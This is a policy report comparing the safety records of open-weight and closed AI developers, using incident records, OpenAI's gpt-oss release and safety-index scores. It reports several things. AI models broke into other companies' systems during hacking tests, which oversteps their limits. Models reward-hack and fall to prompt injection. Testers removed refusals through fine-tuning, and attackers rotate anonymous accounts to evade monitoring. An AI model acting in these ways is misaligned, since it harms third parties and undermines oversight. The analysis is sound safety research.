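Closed developers have long records of misuse partly because they monitor how people use their models. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Two-thirds of them had used AI to write malware, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would have had no accounts to ban or conversations to study.

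Identifying the model used in a cyberattack can depend on the developer's logs. When Hugging Face disclosed a 2026 break-in, it could not tell whether the attacker had used a hosted model or an open-weight one. The public learned which because OpenAI investigated its own systems and published its findings.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned a mass attack using a flaw that the software's maker did not yet know about. Google is highly confident that an AI model helped to find and exploit the flaw, partly because the code contained an invented severity score and textbook-style explanations. Google does not believe the model was Gemini, and it does not name another. The criminals may have used an open-weight model or another company's closed one, so the incident can't be classified as either.

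Some misuse of open-weight models comes to light only because the people responsible also use a closed model. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that users of several Chinese-language ChatGPT accounts researched how to automate phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords) and wanted to run the system on DeepSeek. OpenAI banned the accounts. A count of incidents would probably list this as misuse of ChatGPT, although the users intended to do the phishing with a DeepSeek model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says more generally that attackers may use different models at different stages.

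In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, Bruce Schneier (2025) predicted that within a year attackers would run models locally and developers would lose this visibility into misuse. The prediction was too strong, since closed developers were still finding plenty of misuse in 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm. But the attackers who remain visible may be the less careful ones. Mishcon de Reya warns that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid monitoring.

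Closed developers also do not always know who is using their models or how. Google describes attackers who seek anonymous access to paid AI services, register accounts automatically and switch between them to get around usage limits. Even a known customer's use can be hard to track. According to the Future of Life Institute, when journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about his company's possible role in a US military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the company's system.

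Several open-weight developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, can observe some use of their models because they also sell hosted access. They could monitor those customers and publish what they find, as Anthropic does, but they would not see use outside their own services.

### Other reasons the counts mislead

Attackers may also prefer closed models because they work better. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, concludes that open-weight models speed up the work of expert hackers but can't yet run a fully automated campaign on request. Its example of this speedup is a single person who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to hack at least 14 companies. If capability explains part of the difference, the incident record of open-weight models should get worse as the models improve, even if their developers become no less careful.

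A chatbot with many times more users will probably be involved in more incidents, even if each conversation is equally safe. A fair comparison would divide harm by use, but nobody can measure the use of a model that runs on other people's machines. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, but downloads don't show how many people used it or how often.

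Press attention also affects what reaches the public. Google confirmed its break-ins only after the Wall Street Journal reported them, although Irregular says it had told all the affected companies about the problem in late July. Companies that reporters investigate less may never have to confirm an incident.

Even a database that tries to list every incident can count one twice and describe its harm inconsistently. The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has two entries dated 6 August that appear to describe the same Meta break-in. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says that no damage occurred. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classifies the changes to the other company's systems as harm to property.

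Incident counts also leave out harm that a model helped to prevent. Hugging Face says that GLM-5.2, the open-weight model it used for its investigation, helped it analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder in hours instead of days. The stolen credentials in the logs never had to leave the company's systems.

### Are the higher-scoring companies safer in outcome?

The incident record does not show that companies with better safety grades cause less harm. OpenAI led the Risk Assessment domain in the July 2026 Index because of its broad range of tests and work with outside testers, and in the same month its models broke into Hugging Face during a test. The earliest break-ins by Claude and Gemini date from April and May, before the institute stopped collecting evidence, but the models' developers had not disclosed them, so the reviewers could not consider them.

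Defenders of the scorecards can reply that these accidents happened because the companies were doing the kind of testing the Index rewards. A developer has to let a model attempt real hacking techniques to find out how dangerous it is, and Anthropic ran its tests without the usual filters for that reason. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral have published little or no such testing. A company that doesn't run hacking tests can't have an accident during one. It also won't find the accidents it has had if it never searches its logs. Anthropic's victims hadn't noticed the break-ins, which might have stayed unknown without the company's search.

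The defenders can add that much of the Index concerns catastrophes that have not happened. A safety framework that would stop a company from releasing a model capable of helping with biological weapons may be valuable even if it does nothing to prevent a badly configured test. A few years of smaller incidents cannot show whether such a framework would work.

This reply is strong, but it fits Anthropic better than the others. Hugging Face discovered and announced the break-in to its systems before OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility, and Google kept quiet until a newspaper published the story. Running more tests also doesn't excuse running them carelessly. Anthropic itself says that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

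The reply also does not show whether higher-scoring companies are safer. It explains why they could be safer despite having more known incidents, but the same gaps in the evidence would hide either a good or a poor record at an open-weight developer. If every developer ran a search like Anthropic's, at least the test accidents would be comparable. Open-weight developers such as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral could do this too, because they can log and review their own tests before they publish a model.

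## The same company releasing both ways

OpenAI ran its open-weight model gpt-oss through the same dangerous-capability tests as its closed models. Before deciding whether to publish it, OpenAI also trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as possible. A company can therefore publish a model's weights and still test it carefully. The evidence from three other companies that release models both ways is less clear. Google's closed Gemini models are better documented than its open Gemma models, and Alibaba has published little safety testing for either kind. Meta's safety grade rose after it moved to a closed flagship, but probably not because of that move.

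Country, budget and management stay roughly the same within a company, so differences between its open-weight and closed models are easier to interpret. A useful comparison covers the document published with each model, its dangerous-capability evaluations, any outside testing, any tests after tampering, and the company's stated reasons for releasing it.

### OpenAI: gpt-oss and the closed models of 2025

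OpenAI planned to release gpt-oss in mid-July 2025. A few days before the planned date, its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release to allow more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Gizmodo quotes Altman as explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

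The table compares the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, with OpenAI's closed models of the time. Most of the information comes from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and Wallace and colleagues' paper on worst-case risks.

| | gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | Closed models of mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Model card | System cards |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | The same three areas |
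| Outside experts | Three reviewed the tampering tests, and one of them also ran biology tests | Outside evaluation of GPT-5, for example |
| Tests after tampering | Refusals removed, then extra training in biology or hacking | Refusals removed from some models; extra training for o4-mini, in a trial of the method |
| Decision | Below OpenAI's "High" risk level; weights published | o3 below "High"; ChatGPT agent treated as "High" in biology |

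In OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI calls the gpt-oss document a model card rather than a system card because other companies will build the systems that use the model and decide how to protect them.

The safety training of the open and closed models also seems similar. When OpenAI tried known jailbreaks on four groups of harmful requests, gpt-oss-120b answered safely 98 to 99% of the time and the closed o4-mini did so 97 to 99% of the time. Wallace and colleagues report that on hacking exercises, gpt-oss never refused and the closed o3 refused 0.7% of the time. These comparisons use the same tests on models from the same company, so they are better evidence about the effect of releasing a model's weights than a comparison of Claude with GLM.

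gpt-oss did worse when a user's instructions conflicted with those of the business running the model. It kept the business's hidden instructions secret in 83% of tests, compared with 99% for o4-mini. In another test, users tried to make the model announce that it had granted them access, against the business's instructions. gpt-oss resisted 78% of the time and o4-mini 92%. OpenAI concedes that businesses may therefore find it harder to prevent jailbreaks in gpt-oss by adding instructions of their own. They can train the model further to resist the attacks they encounter, which requires more skill than writing an instruction.

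### How OpenAI tested the worst case

Wallace and colleagues argue that earlier open-weight developers were wrong to estimate possible harm from how often the released model refused unsafe requests, as Google did in its 2024 report on Gemma and Meta did in its report on Llama 3. An attacker can modify the model first, so OpenAI tested what a modified copy could do.

The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training methods. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to almost zero with no loss of general ability. They also trained one version to do better at biology, using web browsing, and another at hacking exercises. OpenAI has not released these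 versions.

The extra training helped considerably in biology, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In further tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the altered model did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1.

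Training the model in hacking made little difference. The original model already complied with the exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. Many of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. None of the models tested, including o3, completed any of the five simulated attacks on a computer network without hints.

Filtering the training data proved a disappointing precaution. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of some biology data for the open-weight model. It had not made the same reduction for o4-mini, yet the two models did about equally well on biology once the researchers had removed their refusals. Other teams have had more success with filtering, and Casper and colleagues suggest that the results may depend on the details of the method. If OpenAI had relied on filtering without testing an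 altered copy of the model, it might have overestimated the protection.

These tests could still have missed dangerous abilities. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training datasets and simple tools, and they did not try to restore the material that OpenAI had filtered out. They also left out better-funded actors. For example, a biology company might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and publish the result, which others could then misuse.

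### The outside review and its limits

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, to review the tampering tests. The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and could question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as urgent. For example, it added training data on laboratory procedures and a new biology test whose questions are not available online.

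METR (2025) describes its own role as more limited. OpenAI would consider only recommendations for additional tests or better ways to bring out dangerous abilities, and only if it could carry them out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's abilities as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a comparison with the earlier draft.

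METR made 17 of the recommendations and considered six urgent. It judges that OpenAI carried out five of the six. The sixth was to have clear criteria for deciding that a model had reached High, and OpenAI only partly addressed it. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't reveal them or explain how it had chosen them.

This omission matters because o3 had already outscored the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations. The exception was a test of finding errors in published laboratory procedures, so METR thought this test could be especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High. The altered gpt-oss scored below the experts on it, but readers can't tell which combination of scores would have led OpenAI to keep the weights private.

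OpenAI gave two reasons for publishing: even the altered model remained below High, and other open-weight models already came close to it on most biology tests. The second reason became stronger during testing. OpenAI had first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1, but then Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, both competitive with the altered gpt-oss.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations criticise the decision for relying on a shifting baseline, depending on OpenAI's internal framework, and lacking external oversight. The first two criticisms are accurate, because OpenAI compared its model with whatever others had already published, and its thresholds are private. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that successive releases could each add little risk but together bring open-weight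 models to a dangerous level.

The third criticism is only partly right. Three outside parties examined the method and OpenAI changed its tests in response, which is more scrutiny than the article suggests. But the criticism holds if oversight means the power to prevent a release, because none of the three could stop the release of gpt-oss. METR's instructions also excluded the question of whether the release was wise.

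### Google: Gemma and Gemini

The natural comparison at Google is between the open-weight Gemma 4 and the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Risk Assessment domain of the AI Safety Index covers only a company's flagship, so Google DeepMind's C+ in July 2026 reflects its work on Gemini. How thoroughly the company tests Gemma models has little effect on that grade. The same is true of any company that keeps its best model closed and publishes the weights of a weaker one.

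There is less evidence about how Google tests Gemma. Casper and colleagues found no mention of tampering tests for Gemma 3, the previous generation, though Google may have run tests it did not report. Their finding does not cover Gemma 4. Gemma 3 and gpt-oss both came from large American companies with closed flagships, but only OpenAI reported what an attacker could do with an altered copy.

Some of Google's safety measures also protect Gemini better than they can protect Gemma. The Future of Life Institute credits Google with strong watermarking, which marks AI-generated material so that others can identify it. But some watermarks depend on the software that runs the model, and Casper and colleagues point out that users can switch these off. Someone who downloads Gemma chooses that software, so the watermarking on Google's own services may not carry over.

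Google has recently extended its safety framework to cover manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and the use of models inside the company. The Future of Life Institute says it remains unclear which internal body could halt a release without senior executives' agreement. This gap matters more for Gemma than for Gemini, because Google can withdraw Gemini if it later finds a problem.

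### Alibaba: the open Qwen models and the Max line

Alibaba's closed models are no better documented than its open ones. Its open-weight Qwen3 family came out with a technical report that contained little about safety, while the closed Qwen4-Max had neither a report nor a model card at launch. Alibaba received its F for Risk Assessment between these two releases, when its flagship was a closed preview of Qwen3.6-Max.

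Alibaba does have people working on safety, in both the Qwen team and its security team, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute says Alibaba discloses more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misalignment, but attributes the company's rating mostly to Chinese regulation rather than to its own leadership on safety. The teams and the regulation are the same whether or not Alibaba publishes a model's weights, so it is not surprising that its open and closed models have similar records.

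To find out whether gpt-oss would add to existing risks, OpenAI ran its biology evaluations on a competitor's open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, using jailbreaks to get past the model's refusals. The results gave the public some information about Qwen3's dangerous abilities, but came too late to affect its release. They probably understate the risk, because OpenAI did not give Qwen3 the extra training it gave gpt-oss. Özcan and colleagues say that Alibaba and DeepSeek released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations.

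Qwen3.8-Max, the only open model in Alibaba's Max line, came between two closed ones in 2026. Comparing the three should be a good test of whether release mode affects safety work, but Alibaba published too little with the latest model for a useful comparison.

### Meta: from Llama to Muse, and partly back

In December 2025, when Meta's flagship was the open-weight Llama 4, the Future of Life Institute gave the company a score of 1.10. By July 2026, the closed Muse Spark had replaced Llama 4 and the score had risen to 1.32. This increase alone is not enough evidence that Meta became more careful when it stopped releasing its best model's weights.

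Meta had published no assessment of Llama 4 under its safety framework and, as far as Casper and colleagues know, no tests of the model after tampering. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found that Meta's framework was more detailed and that its bug bounties covered catastrophic risks, but it still gave Meta a D+ for Risk Assessment.

Meta's overall score rose by only 0.22 points, but this may understate its improvement. The other seven companies in both editions lost 0.22 points on average. If stricter marking caused most of that fall, Meta's gain relative to the others, about 0.44 points, is a better measure of its improvement. Its move from sixth place to fourth is weaker evidence of improvement, because Meta would have finished fourth even with its old score. Z.ai and xAI, which had been just ahead of it, both fell below 0.9.

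At the same time, Meta put new leaders in charge of its AI work, revised its framework and began answering the institute's survey. Answering could add about 0.07 points, a third of the gain. Regulation may have contributed too. According to the institute, five companies, including Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. The last three had kept their flagship models closed all along.

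Some of Meta's changes were for the worse, such as weakening its pledge to pause development. The institute also says that Meta undermined a reasonable whistleblowing policy by enforcing an agreement that stopped a person from criticising the company. Neither the weaker pledge nor the enforcement of that agreement is obviously connected to publishing weights.

Meta's later releases better test whether keeping the flagship closed caused the improvement, because the company began publishing strong open-weight models again, with Muse Glimmer in August 2026 and Muse Spark Open in October. If closed release had been the cause, Meta might have returned to its earlier habits with these models. But Meta says it tested Muse Spark Open under its framework and published the results, which is more than it offered for Llama 4. Llama 4 was also open-weight, so release mode cannot explain this difference.

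### What the pairs can and cannot separate

The company seems to matter more than the release mode in these four cases. OpenAI documented its open and closed models well, and Alibaba documented neither. Meta's testing became easier to inspect between two open-weight releases. Google is the most likely of the four to take more care with its closed models, but it may just publish less about the safety work it does on Gemma.

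gpt-oss shows what an open-weight developer can do, but it is far from typical. Only one of the 37 open-weight model families in RAND's review met all four of its criteria. OpenAI also had particular reasons to be cautious, because it had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2 and had drawn attention to the safety tests by delaying the launch. One such release doesn't establish how OpenAI will treat the next.

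These pairs are also imperfect controls because the open-weight model is usually the weaker one. A company may reasonably test Gemma less than Gemini if Gemma has little ability to help with an attack. This justification is less convincing for an open-weight flagship such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is much closer to the best closed models. A fair comparison would therefore be based on whether each model was tested enough for its abilities and for the changes users can make to it. By that standard, a weaker open-weight model could still need more testing than a stronger closed one.

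Safety tests can also influence which models a company releases with open weights. OpenAI's test results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. A month earlier, it had treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, and it kept that model closed. If companies publish the weights of only the models that pass, their open-weight models will look safer than their closed ones, even if publishing the weights makes any given model more dangerous. The gpt-oss release is therefore little evidence of what OpenAI would have done with a model that it considered High but that competitors had already matched with open weights.

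Finally, the four companies differ from companies that release the weights of all their leading models. OpenAI, Google and Meta had large budgets and established testing teams before they released their latest open-weight models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral have no closed flagship, so we cannot see how carefully they would test one.

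## How the gap changes with the grouping and the indicators

Developers with open-weight flagships average 0.56 on the July 2026 AI Safety Index and developers with closed ones average 1.63, a difference of about one letter grade. Without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the difference shrinks to 0.39, and it disappears if Meta and Alibaba count as open-weight developers because of their earlier releases. The open-weight lead on the transparency index likewise depends on two companies, IBM and AI21 Labs. Except for the transparency index's own comparison of open and closed developers, the averages that follow were calculated for this report from published scores.

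### Who counts as open-weight

The simplest rule is to classify each company by the flagship model that the Future of Life Institute graded. Under this rule, the open-weight group is Z.ai (0.88), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33), with an average score of 0.56. The other six companies average 1.63. The Index's evidence on Alibaba's risk assessment concerns Qwen 3.5 Max, and the benchmark results concern a preview of Qwen3.6-Max. Alibaba had kept the weights of both private, so it falls in the closed group.

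Another rule groups companies by what they are known for, which could make Meta and Alibaba open-weight developers. The table shows how the averages change. Dropping the top three companies changes only the closed average, because all three are closed under every rule.

| Counted as open-weight | Open average | Closed average | Gap | Closed average without the top three | Gap without the top three |
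|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, DeepSeek, Mistral | 0.56 | 1.63 | 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| The same three and Alibaba | 0.64 | 1.78 | 1.15 | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| The same three and Meta | 0.75 | 1.69 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| The same three, Alibaba and Meta | 0.77 | 1.90 | 1.13 | 0.65 | -0.12 |

With all nine companies included, the gap stays close to one point whichever rule we use. Moving Meta and Alibaba from the closed group to the open-weight group raises both averages, because each company scores above the other open-weight developers and below the closed average. Without the top three companies, the result depends on how Meta is classified. The closed developers lead by more than a third of a point if Meta counts as closed, but the two groups are level or the open-weight developers are slightly ahead if it counts as open. In the last row, the closed group is xAI alone, so the comparison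 reflects xAI's score more than the performance of closed developers in general.

No single company produces the overall gap. When companies are grouped by their flagships, leaving out one company at a time gives gaps between 0.87 (without Anthropic) and 1.27 (without xAI). Removing only one company can be misleading when several affect the gap in the same way. Without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still keep the closed average high, and the gap shrinks a lot only when all three are removed.

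China is the only country with both open and closed flagships in the July edition. Z.ai, which is open-weight, scores 0.01 higher than Alibaba, which is closed. Alibaba is ahead on letter grades, with a D- to Z.ai's F in Governance & Accountability and identical grades in the other five domains. DeepSeek is also Chinese and open-weight, and including it lowers the open-weight average to 0.68, about 0.2 below Alibaba. In either case, one closed company is too few for a meaningful comparison.

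Changes in classification also explain most of the apparent growth of the gap between editions. In December 2025, with Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek as the open-weight developers and Alibaba counted as closed, the gap was 0.76. By July it was 1.07, but it would have been only 0.80 with the same eight companies in their December groups. The rest of the increase came from moving Meta, which would otherwise have been the best-scoring open-weight developer in July, to the closed group and adding Mistral, the lowest scorer, to the open-weight group.

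### Could a gap this large be a coincidence?

A permutation test shows how often a gap this large would appear if the "open-weight" label were unrelated to the scores. We assign the label to every possible set of three of the nine companies and count how many sets have an average score at least as low as that of the actual open-weight companies.

There are 84 ways to choose three companies from nine. Only three of them give an average of 0.56 or less:

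- Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI, with 0.48
- Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, with just under 0.56
- Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai, the real open-weight group, with 0.56

Three in 84 is 3.6%, so a random choice of labels would rarely produce an open-weight group that scores so badly. That is below the 5% many researchers treat as worth noticing, but it counts only gaps that favour closed developers. If we would also have reported an open-weight lead of the same size, we should add the three sets that produce one, which raises the figure to six in 84, or 7%.

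There are 20 ways to choose three of the six companies below the top three, and the same three sets have an average of 0.56 or less. That is 15% of the sets, which is weak evidence. With only six companies, the result could not have been lower than one in 20, or 5%, even if the three open-weight developers had taken the bottom three places.

Counting Meta and Alibaba as open-weight makes five of the nine companies open-weight. Of the 126 possible sets of five companies, four (3.2%) score as low as the actual open-weight group. Among the six companies below the top three, four of the six possible sets of five score that low, so there is no evidence of a link between open-weight status and score there.

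A low percentage does not show that release mode explains the gap, because other ways of dividing the same nine companies separate them at least as well. The table compares these groupings, with Google DeepMind counted as American.

| Lower-scoring group | Its average | Average of the rest | Gap | Sets with an average as low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight flagship | 0.56 | 1.63 | 1.07 | 3 of 84 (3.6%) |
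| Based outside the US | 0.64 | 1.78 | 1.15 | 3 of 126 (2.4%) |
| Did not answer the institute's survey | 0.58 | 1.83 | 1.25 | 1 of 126 (0.8%) |

By this test, whether a company answered a questionnaire separates high scores from low ones better than whether it published its flagship model's weights. If we count Alibaba as open-weight but not Meta, the four open-weight companies are exactly the four based outside the US, so we can't use these scores to separate the effect of open weights from the effect of location.

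The test also doesn't support conclusions about open-weight developers in general. That would require something like a random sample, but the institute chose the nine companies for their capability, their region and, in DeepSeek's case, its past. The open-weight label isn't randomly assigned either, since companies choose whether to publish their weights for reasons that may also affect how they handle safety. The same small panel graded all nine companies, so the scores aren't independent, and a reviewer who distrusts open weights could lower three of them.

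These nine are arguably most of the companies that matter at the frontier, in which case there is no wider group to generalise to and the test is unnecessary. The gap of 1.07 would then describe only these nine companies in July 2026. It is still unknown why the gap exists and whether it would persist after another company changes its policy.

### Which domains produce the gap

Converting the domain grades to points shows where the open-weight developers score lower than the closed ones. In Safety Frameworks, for example, the three open-weight developers average 0.23, because Z.ai's D- is worth 0.7 and the Fs of DeepSeek and Mistral are worth 0. The six closed developers' grades range from Anthropic's B- to Alibaba's D- and average 1.73.

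| Domain | Open average | Closed average | Gap | Gap without the top three | Gap with Meta and Alibaba as open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Frameworks | 0.23 | 1.73 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 1.38 |
| Risk Assessment | 0.00 | 1.48 | 1.48 | 0.67 | 1.64 |
| Governance & Accountability | 0.00 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Information Sharing | 0.80 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 1.49 |
| Current Harms | 0.80 | 1.52 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
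| Existential Safety | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

These figures are approximate because the institute apparently rounds its letter grades down. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 is graded C+ (2.3), although it is much closer to a B- (2.7). Converting the letters to numbers therefore gives every company a lower total than its published score, by an average of 0.06 to 0.31 points per domain depending on the company. The difference is largest for Z.ai.

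Safety Frameworks has the largest gap, but Risk Assessment and Governance & Accountability are within 0.05 points of it. That is less than the rounding error, so their order means little. If Meta and Alibaba are counted as open-weight, Risk Assessment has the largest gap. The gaps in these three domains are larger than those in Current Harms and Existential Safety by about four times the average rounding error, so that difference is more reliable.

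Outside the top three companies, the open-weight and closed groups clearly differ most on Safety Frameworks. But this gap depends on only two closed companies, Meta and xAI. Alibaba, which is also closed, gets the same D- as Z.ai.

Below the top three developers, the closed and open-weight groups have the same grades in Current Harms, the domain with the most evidence on how models behave. Alibaba and Z.ai each have a C-, Meta and DeepSeek a D-, and xAI and Mistral an F. Letter grades are broad, so the tie is partly a coincidence. Developers can also get the same grade for different reasons, as xAI lost marks for a documented scandal and Mistral for poor benchmark results.

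The gap in Existential Safety is zero because all six companies have an F. Since F is the lowest grade, some of them could be doing less than others and still have the same grade.

Changing the domain weights has little effect on the gap. If each domain were weighted by its number of indicators, Information Sharing and Current Harms would make up half the total, and the gap would be 1.12 points, compared with 1.16 when the converted grades count equally. The gap depends more on whether a comparison covers documents and procedures or model behaviour.

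Results on behaviour also vary between tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes 17 benchmarks from Gray Swan, an AI safety startup. Open-weight models were generally more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Attackers compromised Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL within 15 attempts 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon.

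Gray Swan also measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but two closed models also did badly, with rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 0.8%. Google would therefore look like the safest developer in a comparison based on prompt injection but not in one based on reward hacking, although the two tests involved different Google models.

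### The transparency index without IBM

The next table, in points out of 100, shows how the open-weight lead on the transparency index depends on which companies are included. Some company totals are estimates, so the averages could be off by about a point.

| Companies included | Open average | Closed average | Open-weight lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 50 | 35 | +15 |
| Without IBM | 39 | 35 | +4 |
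| Without IBM and AI21 Labs | 30 | 35 | -5 |
| Without IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| The eight that the AI Safety Index also grades | 30 | 31 | -1 |

Removing only the best open-weight developers is unfair to that group, so the fourth row also excludes Writer, the best closed developer. There is no gap between the remaining three open-weight and seven closed developers.

The open-weight lead in transparency is also easier to get by chance than the closed lead on the Safety Index. In the permutation test, about 200 of the 1,287 ways to label five of the 13 companies as open-weight, or 15%, give those five an average at least as high as the real open-weight average. Dividing the companies by business model produces a much larger gap. Stanford CRFM notes that companies selling to businesses are considerably more transparent, and the four of them average about 68 points, compared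 with about 29 for the other nine.

The finding that open-weight developers disclose about as much about safety as closed developers depends on including IBM. On the 22 safety indicators, the closed developers lead by only one point with IBM included, 10.6 to 9.6. Without IBM, the open-weight average falls to 6.8, almost four points behind. The finding that open-weight developers disclose more about how they build their models is fairly robust, because they still lead without IBM, by 10.8 points to 4.4, on the 30 indicators about training data, computing power and the model itself.

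The two indexes rank the eight companies they both cover in a similar order, with a rank correlation of roughly 0.8 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). DeepSeek is the main exception, ranking seventh of the eight on the Safety Index and fourth on transparency. Most of the apparent contradiction between the indexes comes from companies that only one of them covers.

The rest comes from how the companies are classified. Wan and colleagues assessed Meta and Alibaba on open-weight models and Mistral on a closed one, but by July 2026 the three companies' flagships were classified the opposite way. If we apply the 2025 labels to the Safety Index's July scores, the overall gap falls from 1.07 to 0.70, and outside the top three, open-weight developers score higher than closed ones, 0.89 to 0.49. The 2025 labels are out of date for the July models, so this is not a better estimate of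 the gap, but the change shows how much the result depends on three companies that each changed their policy within about a year.

### The companies that are missing

The institute chose companies for the Index mainly by model capability, which favours closed developers because their best models are ahead of the open ones. DeepSeek stayed in only by exception, and the reviewers considered its V4 model, which it released after the institute had made its selection. Mistral, new to the July edition, may owe its place partly to the institute's decision to include at least one European company. Without DeepSeek and Mistral, Z.ai would be the only open-weight developer, and the gap would be 0.75 instead of 1.07.

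The same rules leave out IBM and AI21 Labs, whose models are not near the frontier. We can't know what grades they would get, but if IBM matched Anthropic's 2.66, the open-weight average would rise to 1.09 and the gap would fall by about half. Even a perfect 4.3 would not close the gap. If the comparison excludes the top three, IBM would need only about 2.1, a C, to bring the open-weight developers level with Meta, Alibaba and xAI.

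Moonshot and Xiaomi are more serious omissions because they publish the weights of models close to the frontier. To erase the overall gap, the two would have to average more than 3.2, well above any company's score in July. If they scored about the same as Z.ai and DeepSeek, adding them would barely change the gap and would make it harder to attribute to chance.

The transparency index has a different problem, because companies could decline to take part. Wan and colleagues invited ten companies that they did not score. One said it did not regard itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. At least three of the ten (Microsoft, Nvidia and Z.ai) publish open-weight models. If companies with little to disclose were more likely to decline, the open-weight average of 50 is too high. But closed developers such as Adobe also declined, so the true gap could be larger or smaller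 than the measured one.

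## Explanations that follow from releasing the weights

Developers lose several safety controls when they publish a model's weights, but this explains only a small part of open-weight developers' lower scores. On the July 2026 AI Safety Index, the three open-weight developers were furthest behind on testing, written frameworks and governance, and a developer can do all of this work without hosting the model. Release may also weaken the incentive to test, because a developer can argue that its model adds little danger beyond that of models people can already download. Open weights also have safety benefits, which the scorecards barely count.

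### Controls that end with release

A closed developer protects its model partly through the service that provides access to it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) identifies which standard precautions stop working once anyone can download the model. Staff at Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, and Z.ai, an open-weight developer, wrote the framework.

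Filters are separate programs that check a request before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. Someone who runs the weights can leave the filters out, even if the developer published them with the weights.

A developer's staff can look for signs of misuse across many conversations only if requests pass through the developer's servers. When the model runs elsewhere, the developer receives no record of what people ask.

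Identity checks work because the developer can refuse to serve people who fail them. A download site can check people too, but anyone who passes can give a copy to someone who would fail. Tse and colleagues add that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when people upload altered versions.

The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for every customer by replacing the version on its servers. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version, but people must choose to install it, and an attacker who benefits from the flaw will keep using the old one.

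A developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them because it cannot delete existing copies. A company that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later.

Size offers some protection because few people can afford to run and retrain the largest models. But Tse and colleagues point out that one professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for less skilled people to download. They recommend that open-weight developers treat a model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than closed developers would, since they cannot rely on filters or identity checks to reduce the risk.

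Losing these controls could lower a developer's marks for watermarking or for protecting its safeguards. It cannot explain the three Fs in Risk Assessment, since nothing in that domain requires hosting the model. It also poorly explains the Fs in Existential Safety. Tse and colleagues left loss of human control over AI out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse.

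### Marks for the release itself

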